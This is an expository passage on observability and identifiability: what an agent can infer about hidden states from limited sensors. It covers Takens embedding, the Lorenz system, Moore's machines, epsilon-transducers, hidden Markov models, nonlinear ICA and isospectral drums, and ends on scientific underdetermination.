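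$$\Phi(s) = \big(h(s),\, h(f(s)),\, \dots,\, h(f^{2d}(s))\big).$$

For a typical choice of $f$ and $h$, this map is an embedding, which means that different states always give different lists and the translation between states and lists is smooth in both directions. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* (Stark, 1999) gives the exact conditions. The possible states must form a compact manifold, roughly a smooth surface that is finite in extent and has no edges. "Typical" means that the choices of $f$ and $h$ that work are open and dense among all smooth ones. An arbitrarily small adjustment can make a failing choice work, and a choice that works will still work after any small enough adjustment.

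Before Takens, mathematicians knew that $2d+1$ different sensors are typically enough to reconstruct the state. *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) points out that measuring that many independent quantities is unrealistic in many experiments, even when $d$ is small. Takens showed that later readings from one sensor can replace the extra sensors.

A closed loop of states, for which $d = 1$, shows where $2d+1$ comes from. Two readings place each state at a point in a plane, so the loop becomes a curve. The curve may cross itself like a figure eight, so that two different states share the same pair of readings. A small adjustment to the curve moves this crossing but does not remove it. A third reading puts the curve in three-dimensional space, where a small adjustment is enough to separate the strands.

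Sauer (2006) sketches the general argument in *Attractor Reconstruction I*. Covering the set of states with boxes of width $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ boxes, which make about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ pairs. The chance that a random adjustment makes a given pair overlap in a space of $n$ readings is about $\varepsilon^{n}$. The expected number of overlaps is therefore about $\varepsilon^{n-2d}$, which goes to zero as the boxes shrink if $n$ is greater than $2d$.

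The argument uses only the number of boxes, so it also works for sets that are not smooth surfaces. Systems with friction usually settle onto a set of states called an attractor. The attractor of a chaotic system is often a fractal. Its box-counting dimension is the number $d$ for which covering it takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ boxes of side $\varepsilon$, and $d$ need not be a whole number. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli proved in 1991 that for a typical sensor any number of readings above $2d$ is enough, as long as the system does not have too many short cycles. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension slightly above 2, so five readings are enough, compared with seven for a general three-dimensional system. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) lowers this threshold from $2d$ to $d$ for an agent that can ignore sets of states with probability zero, so three readings are enough for the Lorenz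 attractor.

### What the agent recovers

The theorem helps an agent that doesn't know the law. Stark explains that when the hidden system advances one step, the list drops its oldest reading and gains a new one. Since the list determines the state, it also determines the new reading. The agent can estimate the rule that takes each list to the next using only its record. This rule is the hidden law in different coordinates, so it has the same equilibria, cycles and Lyapunov exponents.

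Chemists have used such a reconstruction to control a real system. Sauer describes a 1992 experiment by Showalter and colleagues on the Belousov–Zhabotinskii reaction, in which a mixture of many chemicals can oscillate chaotically. They measured one voltage, from an electrode sensitive to bromide, and used readings 13 seconds apart as coordinates. They turned the chaotic oscillation into a regular one by slightly adjusting the inflow of reactants.

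The agent does not recover the original coordinates because, as *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007), a notebook page, explains, relabeling the hidden states does not change the observations. In the Lorenz equations, for example, one could define $Z = 2z$ and replace $z$ with $Z/2$ throughout. The records of $x$ and $y$ would stay the same, so an agent that sees only those variables and doesn't know the equations cannot determine the scale of $z$.

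*A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) tested an algorithm that had to learn the law of a system from observations that alternated between two coordinates and never included the third. The algorithm recovered the two observed coordinates with a root-mean-square error of 0.0068. The paper reports no error for the third coordinate, because the data could not identify its true value, and describes the one the algorithm produced as "somewhat uninterpretable". This may not matter for an agent that only needs to predict its readings.

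### The Lorenz system from one variable

An agent that knows the Lorenz equations and measures only $x$ can calculate the other two variables. The first equation, $\dot x = \sigma(y-x)$, gives

$$y = x + \frac{\dot x}{\sigma},$$

and the second, $\dot y = x(r-z)-y$, then gives

$$z = r - \frac{y + \dot y}{x}.$$

Suppose that $x = 5$, $\dot x = 30$ and $\ddot x = 20$. With the usual constants, $y = 5 + 30/10 = 8$. Differentiating the formula for $y$ gives $\dot y = 30 + 20/10 = 32$, so $z = 28 - (8+32)/5 = 20$. The agent can estimate both derivatives from a few closely spaced readings of $x$.

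The formula for $z$ divides by $x$, so it breaks down whenever the circulation reverses and $x$ passes through zero. If the estimate of $\dot y$ is wrong by 1, the error in $z$ is 0.2 when $x = 5$ but 20 when $x = 0.05$, which is almost half of $z$'s range. *A sliding mode observer perspective on chaos synchronisation of turbulent flows* (2026) shows that with one more derivative of $x$, $z$ is locally unobservable only where $x$ and $y$ are both zero. From such a state $x$ stays at zero forever, so no record of $x$ reveals $z$. But the law also makes $z$ shrink by a factor of about 14 per unit of time, so the agent soon knows that $z$ is close to zero without measuring it. Control engineers call such a system "detectable".

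*Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series* (2026) measured how unevenly $x$ and its derivatives respond to changes in the hidden state. Its coefficient is 1 if they respond equally to changes in every direction and close to 0 if they barely respond to changes in one of them. Every sample from the Lorenz system scored below 0.001, so the weakest response was less than about a thirtieth of the strongest. For the Rössler system, another standard chaotic system with three variables, the median was 0.013, which puts the weakest response at about a ninth of the strongest. The paper tested twelve possible sensors for the Lorenz system, and none had a median more than five times that of $x$. The theorem does not distinguish between the two systems, although the Lorenz system is much harder to reconstruct from real data.

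An agent may not need the whole state. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) considers an agent that measures $x$ and needs only $y$. The formula for $y$ does not divide by $x$, so the estimate is equally reliable everywhere on the attractor.

Measuring $z$ alone fails in a different way, because it cannot distinguish a state $(x, y, z)$ from its mirror image $(-x, -y, z)$, which is also a possible state. Changing the signs of $x$ and $y$ reverses $\dot x$ and $\dot y$ but leaves $\dot z = xy - bz$ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel in $xy$. The two states therefore remain mirror images and produce identical records of $z$ forever. In the fluid, they correspond to circulation in opposite directions.

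The agent is missing exactly one bit, the direction of circulation at a single moment, and it cannot learn this from $z$ however long it watches. If it had that bit, it could use the law and its record of $z$ to work out every reversal before and after that moment.

Standard measures of observability can overlook this. *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) notes that a common index, calculated from the form of the equations, ignores the symmetry. A statistic that tests whether nearby points in the reconstruction correspond to nearby states did detect the symmetry, giving $z$ a score of only 0.048. Even a reconstruction from $x$ is slightly distorted. The mirror operation changes the sign of every reading of $x$, so it reverses all the coordinates of the reconstruction but only two of the three in the original system. *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using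 Delay Differential Analysis* (2020) states that an observer must measure at least two variables to reconstruct the symmetry correctly.

### A sensor that only emits pulses

A nerve cell produces nearly identical pulses, so any information they carry must be in their timing. Sauer models such a sensor as a device that adds up a positive signal, emits a pulse when the total reaches a threshold, and starts again from zero. He proved that, for a typical signal, successive intervals between pulses determine the system's state if the number of intervals is more than twice the attractor's dimension. In his example, the device adds up $(x+2)^2$ from the Lorenz system with a threshold of 60, and five successive intervals are enough.

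Sauer also describes an experiment on living nerve cells. Richardson, Imhoff, Grigg and Collins stretched pieces of rat skin in either a chaotic or a random pattern and recorded the pulses from ten sensory neurons. They tried to predict each interval between pulses from what had followed similar sequences earlier in the record. In eight of the neurons, the predictions for random stretching were no better than guessing the average interval, while those for chaotic stretching were significantly better for up to three to six intervals ahead. A ninth neuron gave similar results. The method failed in one trial of the tenth, which fired so slowly that the intervals between its pulses were longer than the time over which the stretching was predictable. The experiment shows that the pulses preserved some of the deterministic structure of the stretching, but not that the stretching itself could be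 reconstructed from them.

### When the conditions fail

Takens's theorem requires the system to have a finite number of dimensions. If a loop of conveyor belt has $n$ places, each painted a shade of grey, and moves past a light meter one place at a time, the agent needs $n$ readings to learn the whole pattern. If the belt is endless, any finite record leaves infinitely many places unseen. Many systems that formally have infinitely many dimensions, such as fluids with friction, settle onto attractors with finitely many, though the number may still be very large. Versions of the theorem cover these systems.

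A system is no longer deterministic when random shocks affect its state. Mathematicians can make it deterministic by including the infinite sequence of shocks, one random number per step, in the state, which then has infinitely many dimensions. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) proves embedding theorems for such systems. Sauer describes the aim as reconstructing the state for each given sequence of shocks. The translation from readings to states then depends on the sequence, so an agent that has not seen the shocks may not know which translation to use. *Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise* (Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues, 1998) also proves a theorem for systems that receive an independent random push at every step, but that theorem requires several simultaneous signals instead of one.

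The theorem also assumes a closed system, and few real systems are closed. Stark considers a pendulum driven by an outside force, such as a motor. Even if the agent counts the motor as part of the system, the theorem doesn't cover an instrument that measures the pendulum's displacement. It covers only typical sensors, and a typical sensor of the combined system would respond directly to both the motor and the pendulum.

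Stark proved that the reconstruction still works under mild conditions on the driving system. If describing the pendulum's state takes $m$ numbers and describing the motor's takes $n$, then $2(m+n)+1$ readings of the pendulum typically determine both states. An agent that already knows what the motor is doing needs only $2m+1$ readings, except possibly at isolated states of the motor. The guarantee fails for an agent that takes one reading per turn of the motor, because every reading comes at the same phase of the motor, and two different phases can produce identical records.

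An agent with a narrow sensor can therefore learn about things that its sensor doesn't measure directly. But $n$ has to include everything that influences the pendulum, including vibration from passing lorries. This requirement is even harder to meet in a financial market, where prices react to news from all over the world. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026), which trains models to reconstruct the full state from a record of one variable, applies its method to the past returns of a Vanguard S&P 500 fund. The theorem does not guarantee that past returns determine the state of the market.

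The sensor may not be typical. The simplest example is a broken sensor that always gives the same reading. A sensor of $z$ in the Lorenz system is also atypical, because mirror-image states give exactly the same reading. A sensor that measured $z + 0.001x$ would break the symmetry and, in theory, reveal the direction of circulation, but only if it were accurate enough to detect so small a difference. *Delay Embedding of Periodic Orbits Using a Fixed Observation Function* (2017) notes that the sensor is fixed in many applications, whereas the standard theorems rely on adjusting it. Symmetry is common in nature and engineering, so an agent can't assume that its sensor is typical.

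At some sampling rates, no single continuous sensor can distinguish every state. Suppose a wheel turns steadily and the agent takes two readings per turn. Let $h(\theta)$ be the reading at angle $\theta$. The difference $h(\theta) - h(\theta + \pi)$ changes sign when $\theta$ advances by half a turn, so if $h$ is continuous, the difference must be zero at some angle. A wheel starting at that angle and one starting 180° away give the same constant record. Sauer uses this argument to explain why his theorem restricts short cycles. Changing the interval between readings usually solves the problem.

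### Noise amplification

Takens's theorem does not contradict the data-rate theorem, because it assumes exact readings, and an exact reading of a continuous quantity would contain infinitely many bits. Real sensors round their readings and add errors. The theorem guarantees that different states give different lists of readings, but the difference can be too small to detect. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that the map from states to lists may place distant states close together and close states far apart. If two distant states have nearly the same list, a small error is enough to mistake one for the other.

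The errors tend to grow with the number of hidden variables. In the Lorenz system, the agent needs the first derivative of $x$ to find $y$ and the second to find $z$. A variable that affects the sensor only through a longer chain of others requires a higher derivative. If each reading may be wrong by one millionth and the readings are 0.1 time units apart, the error in a second derivative can reach 0.0004. For a fourth derivative it can reach 0.16, and for a tenth about ten million. Spacing the readings further apart reduces these errors, but in a chaotic system it also makes the readings harder to relate to one another. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) warns that using too many readings in the list exponentially amplifies the noise in the reconstruction.

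*State Space Reconstruction in the Presence of Noise* (Casdagli, Eubank and colleagues, 1991) calculates how noise amplification varies between systems under the best possible reconstruction. Noise amplification is proportional to the prediction error that remains even when the agent has an ideal model. When the system's dimension and Lyapunov exponents are large enough, the result is "an explosion in the noise amplification" however the agent reconstructs the state. The readings are then indistinguishable in practice from a random process, even though the system follows a deterministic law. Because the calculation already assumes an ideal model, a larger model cannot remove this error. The agent needs a more accurate sensor, or an additional one closer to the hidden variables.

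### How much data a reconstruction takes

Five readings may determine the state of the Lorenz system, but only if the agent knows how to convert them into that state. An agent that doesn't know the system's law has to learn the conversion from examples, and the number it needs depends heavily on the dimension. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, estimated the minimum for methods that compare nearby states.

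Suppose the agent wants to find states that lie within a tenth of the attractor's width of each other. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that two randomly chosen states are that close is roughly $10^{-d}$. A record of $N$ readings contains about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the agent can expect to find at least one close pair only if

$$N \gtrsim 10^{d/2}.$$

For $d = 4$, this is about 100 readings, which take under two minutes to collect at one reading per second. For $d = 40$, it is $10^{20}$ readings, which would take about 3 billion years even at a thousand readings per second.

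These figures are lower limits, since a single close pair provides very little information. To predict from an earlier state similar to the present one, the agent needs a match for that particular state, which takes about $10^d$ readings, or 10,000 for $d = 4$ and $10^{40}$ for $d = 40$.

Recent work on learned reconstruction mostly concerns low-dimensional systems. *Physics-guided curriculum learning for the identification of reaction-diffusion dynamics from partial observations* (2026) reports that methods for recovering laws from partial measurements have succeeded mainly on systems that a few variables can describe. Methods for larger systems often build known physical equations into the model.

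Eckmann and Ruelle's estimate applies to an agent that doesn't know the form of the law and has to learn it by comparing states. By Kálmán's test, an agent that already knows the law of an observable linear system with 40 variables can calculate the system's state from 40 exact readings.

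## Different worlds that produce the same observations

Most of the failures in the previous section came from noise or too little data. Others would remain even with perfect readings, unlimited time and a model of any size. For example, in the ring of eight rooms with lamps in rooms 1 and 5, the agent can never learn which half it is in. After at most three readings, it can narrow its position to two rooms, such as 3 and 7, and predict every later reading correctly. But it can't use those readings to rule out either room, because the two candidates always have the same lighting as it moves to room 4 or 8, then to room 5 or 1.

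Rooms 3 and 7 are observationally equivalent: whatever actions the agent takes, every sequence of readings is equally likely from either room. Whole worlds can also be equivalent. For example, this ring of eight rooms is equivalent to a ring of four rooms with one lamp.

Bayes's rule shows why more evidence does not help. If $V$ and $W$ are two possible worlds and $h$ is the agent's record, then

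$$\frac{P(V\mid h)}{P(W\mid h)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(h\mid V)}{P(h\mid W)} .$$

When two worlds are equivalent, the last factor is 1 for every possible record. An agent that starts out thinking the ring of four is three times as likely as the ring of eight will still think so after a billion readings.

### Machines that the experimenter cannot open

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine from the outside. The machine has a finite number of states. Pressing a button moves it to another state by a fixed rule, and a display shows a symbol that depends only on the state.

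An experimenter who knows the rule can find the equivalent states by sorting. In the ring with two lamps, the present reading separates rooms 1 and 5 from the other six. Among those six, only rooms 4 and 8 lead to a lit room, so they form a new group. The next round separates rooms 3 and 7 from rooms 2 and 6, and after that no group splits. The same procedure works for any machine. The first reading creates at least two groups (unless all the states are equivalent), and each later round either adds a group or ends the sorting. A machine with $n$ states has at most $n$ groups, so two states that can produce different readings can do so within $n-1$ readings.

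Even when no two states are equivalent, the experimenter may be unable to find out which one the machine started in. Moore proved this with a machine that has four states and two buttons.

| State | Display | After button 0 | After button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Suppose the machine is in state A. The display shows 0, which leaves A, B and C as possibilities. Pressing button 0 would rule out B as the initial state, but it sends both A and C to state D, and no later experiment can distinguish them. Pressing button 1 would rule out C, but it sends both A and B to state C. The experimenter can press only one button first, so no single experiment can establish that the machine started in A. With two copies of the machine in the same state, one press on each would be enough. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a short account of the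 theorem, compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because the experiment that answers one question about the initial state makes another unanswerable.

The experimenter loses information only about the past. After one press, the display always shows the machine's current state. More generally, Moore showed that if no two of a machine's $n$ states are equivalent, an experiment of at most $n(n-1)/2$ presses determines the machine's state at the end.

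### Why a limit on size matters

Moore also considered an experimenter who does not know the machine's rule and has to discover it, and proved that the outcome of any finite experiment fits more than one machine. For example, an agent that has seen a light at every eighth step for 1,000 steps may be in a ring of eight rooms, or in a ring of 2,000 rooms where every eighth room is lit except for one with a burnt-out lamp that the agent has not reached yet. These two rings are not equivalent, because the agent will eventually reach the burnt-out lamp. But after any finite time, a larger ring with a later exception still fits the record.

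If the agent knows that its ring has at most eight rooms, however, it can predict all later readings after the first 15. We can list the rooms of any two such rings together, at most 16 in all, and sort them as before. This shows that two starting points that ever give different readings must do so within the first 15. The agent still can't tell a ring of four rooms from an equivalent ring of eight.

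Moore proved a similar result for machines with buttons. Suppose the experimenter knows that a machine has $n$ states, $m$ buttons and $p$ possible symbols, that no two states are equivalent, and that some sequence of presses leads from any state to any other. Then an experiment of at most

$$\frac{n^{nm+2}\,p^{n}}{n!}$$

presses is enough to identify the machine, apart from the names of its states. The expression is roughly the number of candidate machines multiplied by the presses needed to eliminate each one. For four states, two buttons and two symbols it comes to about 700,000 presses. For eight states it is about $10^{14}$, or 3.6 million years at one press per second. These are guarantees for the worst case, and a clever experimenter may need far fewer.

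The limit on size has to come from outside the experiment, since every finite record also fits larger machines.

### Interfaces and world models

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study the same problem for worlds that involve chance. They ask how far a designer can simplify a simulation for testing AI agents without any agent, however intelligent, being able to notice the difference.

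Their starting point is the interface, the set of all probabilities

$$p(y_0,\dots,y_t \mid a_0,\dots,a_t)$$

of a sequence of readings $y$ given a sequence of actions $a$. Later actions cannot affect earlier readings. The interface contains everything that the agent could ever observe about its surroundings, but it does not mention any hidden state. It is also an unwieldy way to describe a world. With two actions and two possible readings, the interface for just ten steps already contains about a million probabilities.

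A world model generates them more compactly by adding a hidden state $s_t$. The probabilities of the present reading must depend only on the present state and action, and later actions must not affect earlier states. If the next state also depends only on the present state, action and reading, the model is a transducer. One can specify a transducer by giving the probability $\kappa(y,s' \mid a,s)$ that it produces reading $y$ and moves to state $s'$ when it is in state $s$ and receives action $a$. The partially observable Markov decision process from the first section is one kind of transducer.

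Every interface has at least one transducer, because the agent's complete history can serve as the state. This is very wasteful, so Rosas and colleagues merge states that behave alike, a procedure called bisimulation. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action, they have the same probability of giving each reading and the same probability of leading to each group. Replacing each group with a single state leaves the interface unchanged. In the ring with two lamps, this merges rooms 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8, leaving a ring of four.

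Merging does not always produce the smallest possible model. Suppose a world has three states, H, T and M. H always produces heads, and T always produces tails. M produces either with equal probability, then moves to H after heads and to T after tails, so a world that starts in M repeats its first result forever. A model with only H and T has the same interface if it starts in each with probability one half. Merging cannot find this smaller model, because M is not equivalent to either H or T. No agent could tell whether chance settled the result at the first toss, as in the three-state world, or whether it was fixed beforehand, as in the two-state one.

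Rosas and colleagues can remove such redundancies by allowing negative "probabilities" in the model. The negative values cancel out in the predictions, but the model cannot work as a simulation that moves from one state to another.

### The smallest model an agent can compute

An agent cannot look up the hidden state, so any model it uses in real time has to work from its history. Rosas and colleagues therefore group histories instead of hidden states. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong together if they give the same predictions for every future,

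$$p(y_t,\dots,y_{t+L}\mid h,a_t,\dots,a_{t+L}) = p(y_t,\dots,y_{t+L}\mid h',a_t,\dots,a_{t+L}),$$

for all lengths $L$, all readings and all actions. The groups are the states of a transducer called the epsilon-transducer, which Barnett and Crutchfield introduced in 2015.

The epsilon-transducer for the ring with two lamps has seven states. Four represent the places in the repeating pattern, once the agent has found its place. The other three are for an agent that has seen no light and has had zero, one or two dark readings. The ring of four rooms gives the same seven states. In the example with heads and tails, the epsilon-transducer includes state M, which seemed unnecessary but here represents what the agent knows before the first toss.

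Rosas and colleagues prove that this model is unique, apart from the names of its states. If a model gives the correct probabilities and its state contains no information about future readings beyond what the history provides, merging its equivalent states always produces the epsilon-transducer. Two agents could explain the same readings differently, one by lamps in a ring of rooms and the other by a rotating drum with holes, but if both predict as well as possible, their models will reduce to the same one.

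This is why Rosas and colleagues treat the epsilon-transducer as the boundary of what an agent can learn through its interface. If two histories fall in different groups, some sequence of actions would lead to different probabilities for the readings, so telling the histories apart matters for prediction. If a feature of the world doesn't affect the epsilon-transducer, no future reading depends on it. Whether such a feature could still matter is a philosophical question for a later section.

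This boundary applies only to predictions, and an agent may also know things about the past that no longer help it predict. Suppose Moore's machine shows 0, and shows 0 again after the experimenter presses button 0. The experimenter can conclude that the machine started in B. It is now in A, and its future doesn't depend on how it got there. The epsilon-transducer therefore doesn't record where the machine started, but the experimenter can still remember.

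The smallest model can still be very large. If the sensor in the ring is wrong one time in ten, the agent never becomes certain which room it is in. It can have infinitely many degrees of confidence, each with its own predictions, so the epsilon-transducer has infinitely many states even though the ring has only eight rooms. The theorem also assumes that the exact probabilities of the interface are known, but a real agent has to estimate them from a finite record.

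### A deck of cards seen only by colour

Rosas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that handles a deck of cards. At each step it sees only whether the top card is red or black, and can then either move that card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. A full deck has $52!$ possible orders, about $8\times10^{67}$, so a transducer that tracks every card needs that many states.

According to Rosas and colleagues, the robot needs to remember only how many red and how many black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. This would be correct if each card left the deck after the robot had seen it. With $r$ red and $b$ black cards gone, the chance that the next one is red would be

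$$\frac{26-r}{52-r-b},$$

or about 42% after ten red and four black cards. There are only $27\times27=729$ possible pairs of counts.

But in their example the cards go to the bottom, so they come round again. A robot that sees red and then black has the same counts as one that sees black and then red, so both should make the same predictions for the next 50 cards. The 53rd card since the shuffle, however, is the first one again, and it will be red for one robot and black for the other. The robot therefore has to remember the order of the colours, and its epsilon-transducer has about $10^{15}$ states, far more than 729 but still smaller than the number of deck orders by a factor of nearly $10^{53}$.

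After one full pass without a shuffle, the robot knows the colour at every position. There are about $5\times10^{14}$ ways to arrange 26 red and 26 black cards by colour, so it has gained 48.8 bits. The complete order of the deck contains 225.6 bits. The other 176.8 bits specify which red card is at each red position and which black card is at each black position. A second pass provides none of them, because it shows the same colours in the same order.

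### When a record determines a hidden Markov model

If an agent watches but never acts, a transducer becomes a hidden Markov model. The model has $r$ hidden states, a table of probabilities for moving between them, and a second table with the probability of each reading in each state. In 1957 Blackwell and Koopmans posed the problem of recovering the hidden process from the probabilities of the readings.

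Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give different probabilities for the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and shows "heads" if the number is positive and "tails" otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so someone who sees only heads and tails can estimate the ratio but cannot determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20.

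Hidden Markov models do much better than this example might suggest. Petrie proved in 1969 that, for a known number of hidden states, the probabilities of the readings determine both tables, apart from the names of the states, for all parameters except a set of measure zero. If one picked the parameters at random, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, gave a new proof and showed how long the blocks of readings need to be. If the sensor has $\kappa$ possible readings, the probabilities of blocks of $2k+1$ consecutive readings are enough when

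$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1}\ge r .$$

With eight hidden states and a one-bit sensor, $k$ must be 7, so blocks of 15 readings are enough. A sensor with four possible readings needs blocks of only five. One bit per step is therefore usually enough to determine the law of a hidden process with eight states, if the agent knows the exact probabilities of all 32,768 possible 15-reading blocks.

The ring with two lamps is one of the exceptions, because its two halves are exactly alike. Suppose instead that the lamp in room 5 fails to light on one visit in a hundred, while the lamp in room 1 never fails. An agent that knows this, and has already found its place in the pattern of four, can identify its half of the ring as soon as it sees dark where it expected light. But it passes room 5 only once every eight steps, so it waits 800 steps on average. If the lamp failed once in a million visits,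 the average wait would be 8 million steps. Even if the exceptions have probability zero, an agent has some chance of being in a world close to one, where learning can take a very long time.

Allman and colleagues stress that their method depends on knowing the number of hidden states. Otherwise, one can always split a state into two identical copies, as when the ring of four is expanded into the ring of eight.

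### Separating independent causes

In the examples so far, the sensor merges different states into one reading, but an agent can also fail to identify the causes of its readings when the sensor loses no information. Suppose two people speak at once and two microphones record different mixtures of their voices. If the mixing is linear, the recordings are $x = As$, where $s$ contains the two voices and $A$ contains the unknown weights. Independent component analysis estimates both $s$ and $A$ by assuming only that the voices are statistically independent.

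Whether the original voices can be recovered depends on the shape of their distributions. If both signals follow a bell curve with the same spread, plotting one against the other gives a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, so the data do not show which directions correspond to the original voices. If both signals are spread evenly between two limits, the cloud is a square, and its edges show the directions. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that non-Gaussian signals (those that do not follow a bell curve) can be identified this way, except for their order, sign and scale.

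This breaks down if the mixing can be nonlinear, $x=f(s)$, even when $f$ is smooth and reversible. The mathematician Georges Darmois gave the essential construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. For any two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can define

$$z(\xi_1,\xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1),$$

which is always independent of $x_1$. Take the heights and weights of a large group of people. Replace each person's weight with their percentile among people of the same height. Height and this percentile are independent, and together they reproduce the original data exactly. But one could just as well keep weight and replace height with a percentile among people of the same weight. The data support both pairs of "independent causes" equally well, along with infinitely many others. More data would only make the percentiles more precise.

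Researchers have restored identifiability by adding assumptions, several of which involve time. Darmois's construction treats each measurement as a separate draw. But if the sources are independent of each other and each depends on its own past, the present value of one must also be independent of every earlier value of the other. A candidate solution must then meet many more conditions. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that, under suitable technical assumptions, these conditions are enough to recover each source, apart from a stretching of its scale.

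Another approach uses changes in the sources, such as speakers who become louder and quieter at different times. Suppose the recording consists of segments $\tau=0,1,2,\dots$, and in each segment the log-probability of source $i$ has the form $b_i(s_i)+\lambda_{\tau,i}\,q_i(s_i)$, where only the number $\lambda_{\tau,i}$ changes between segments. The log-probability of a measurement $x$ is then

$$\log p_\tau(x)=\sum_i\big[b_i(s_i)+\lambda_{\tau,i}\,q_i(s_i)\big]+\log|\det J(x)| ,$$

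where the last term describes how the mixing stretches or compresses the data near $x$. The mixing is the same in every segment, so subtracting the equation for segment 0 removes both this term and the $b_i$:

$$\log p_\tau(x)-\log p_0(x)=\sum_i(\lambda_{\tau,i}-\lambda_{0,i})\,q_i(s_i).$$

The right-hand side is a linear mixture of the quantities $q_i(s_i)$. If there are more segments than sources and the sources vary differently enough, linear methods can separate these quantities. In the simplest models $q_i(s_i)$ is the square of the source, so the source's sign remains unknown.

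Any other observed variable that changes the distributions of the sources, such as the country in an international survey, can replace the segment number. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies how many samples recovery takes with such auxiliary variables. Identifiability proofs leave this question open because they assume unlimited data. Other results restrict the mixing instead. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves identifiability without auxiliary variables when the mixing is sparse, so that each source affects only some of the measurements. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) takes a geometric approach based on differences in how the sources influence the measurements.

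An agent can sometimes discover that an assumption of this kind is false, for instance if no way of unmixing the data produces independent sources. But it cannot confirm the assumption by finding independent sources that fit the data perfectly, because the real causes may depend on each other and be mixed by a different function that gives the same data.

### Drums that sound the same

In 1966 the mathematician Mark Kac asked whether one can hear the shape of a drum. A drumhead with a fixed edge vibrates at a particular set of frequencies. Apart from a constant that depends on the skin, these are the square roots of the numbers $\lambda$ for which

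$$-\Delta u = \lambda u$$

has a nonzero solution $u$ that vanishes along the edge. The function $u$ gives the height of the vibrating skin at each point, and $\Delta u$ measures its curvature. Kac's listener has perfect hearing and knows the entire infinite list of frequencies.

If the listener knows that the drum is a rectangle, the two lowest frequencies are enough to determine its sides. For sides $a\ge b$, the two smallest values of $\lambda$ are $\pi^2(1/a^2+1/b^2)$ and $\pi^2(4/a^2+1/b^2)$. Their difference, $3\pi^2/a^2$, gives $a$, and either value then gives $b$. The full list of frequencies distinguishes any triangle from all other triangles, and a circular drum from drums of every other shape. For a drum of any shape, the full list determines the area.

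A drum's frequencies do not always determine its shape. Gordon, Webb and Wolpert (1992), in *One cannot hear the shape of a drum*, constructed two drums with different outlines and exactly the same frequencies. As *Spectral geometry* (2026) explains, each consists of seven identical triangles, joined in a different arrangement. One can cut any vibration of the first drum into its seven triangular pieces, then add and subtract these pieces to form a vibration of the second drum. The pieces join smoothly, the edge stays still and the frequency does not change. Since this also works in reverse, neither drum has a frequency that the other lacks.

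A real listener would also hear how loud each frequency is, which depends on where the drummer strikes. This extra information does not always tell two drums apart. In *Some planar isospectral domains*, Buser, Conway and colleagues (1994) found two differently shaped drums that produce the same frequencies at the same strengths when each is struck at a particular point.

*Hearing the shape of a drum by knocking around* (Wang, Wyman and Xi, 2024) proves that a listener who knocks at every point can determine the drum's shape, provided that no two independent vibrations share a frequency. The listener must keep track of which point produced which sound, but does not need to know any distances. The strength of each frequency at a point gives the square of the vibration's height there. The height changes sign across the lines where the skin stays still, so the listener can reconstruct the whole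 pattern of each vibration except for its overall sign. The patterns and frequencies together determine all the distances on the drum.

Almost all shapes meet the condition about shared frequencies, but Wang and colleagues show that the condition is needed. Their counterexamples are flat tori, spaces without edges where traveling far enough in certain directions leads back to the starting point. In four or more dimensions, some differently shaped flat tori have the same frequencies. A knock sounds the same at every point on a flat torus, so knocking in a second place gives the listener no new information.

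## Do differences that no observation can settle matter?

An agent in the ring with two lamps will never find out whether it is in room 3 or room 7, since its readings will be the same either way. This can matter only if the agent cares about something besides its readings. Suppose a button in room 7 feeds a caged animal, an identical button in room 3 locks the animal's food away, and neither has any effect the sensor can detect. An agent that wants the animal to eat has to guess whether to press. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the reward depends on the hidden state, so two observationally equivalent states can have different rewards, as long as the agent never observes the reward.

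Philosophers of science have mostly asked what an inquirer has good reason to believe about such differences, rather than whether the differences matter. They call the problem underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory to believe.

### What present data and all possible data leave open

Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is transient because looking in the bag would settle it.

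Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence could decide between the competing theories. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example is Newton's physics, which gives the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no experiment can measure that velocity.

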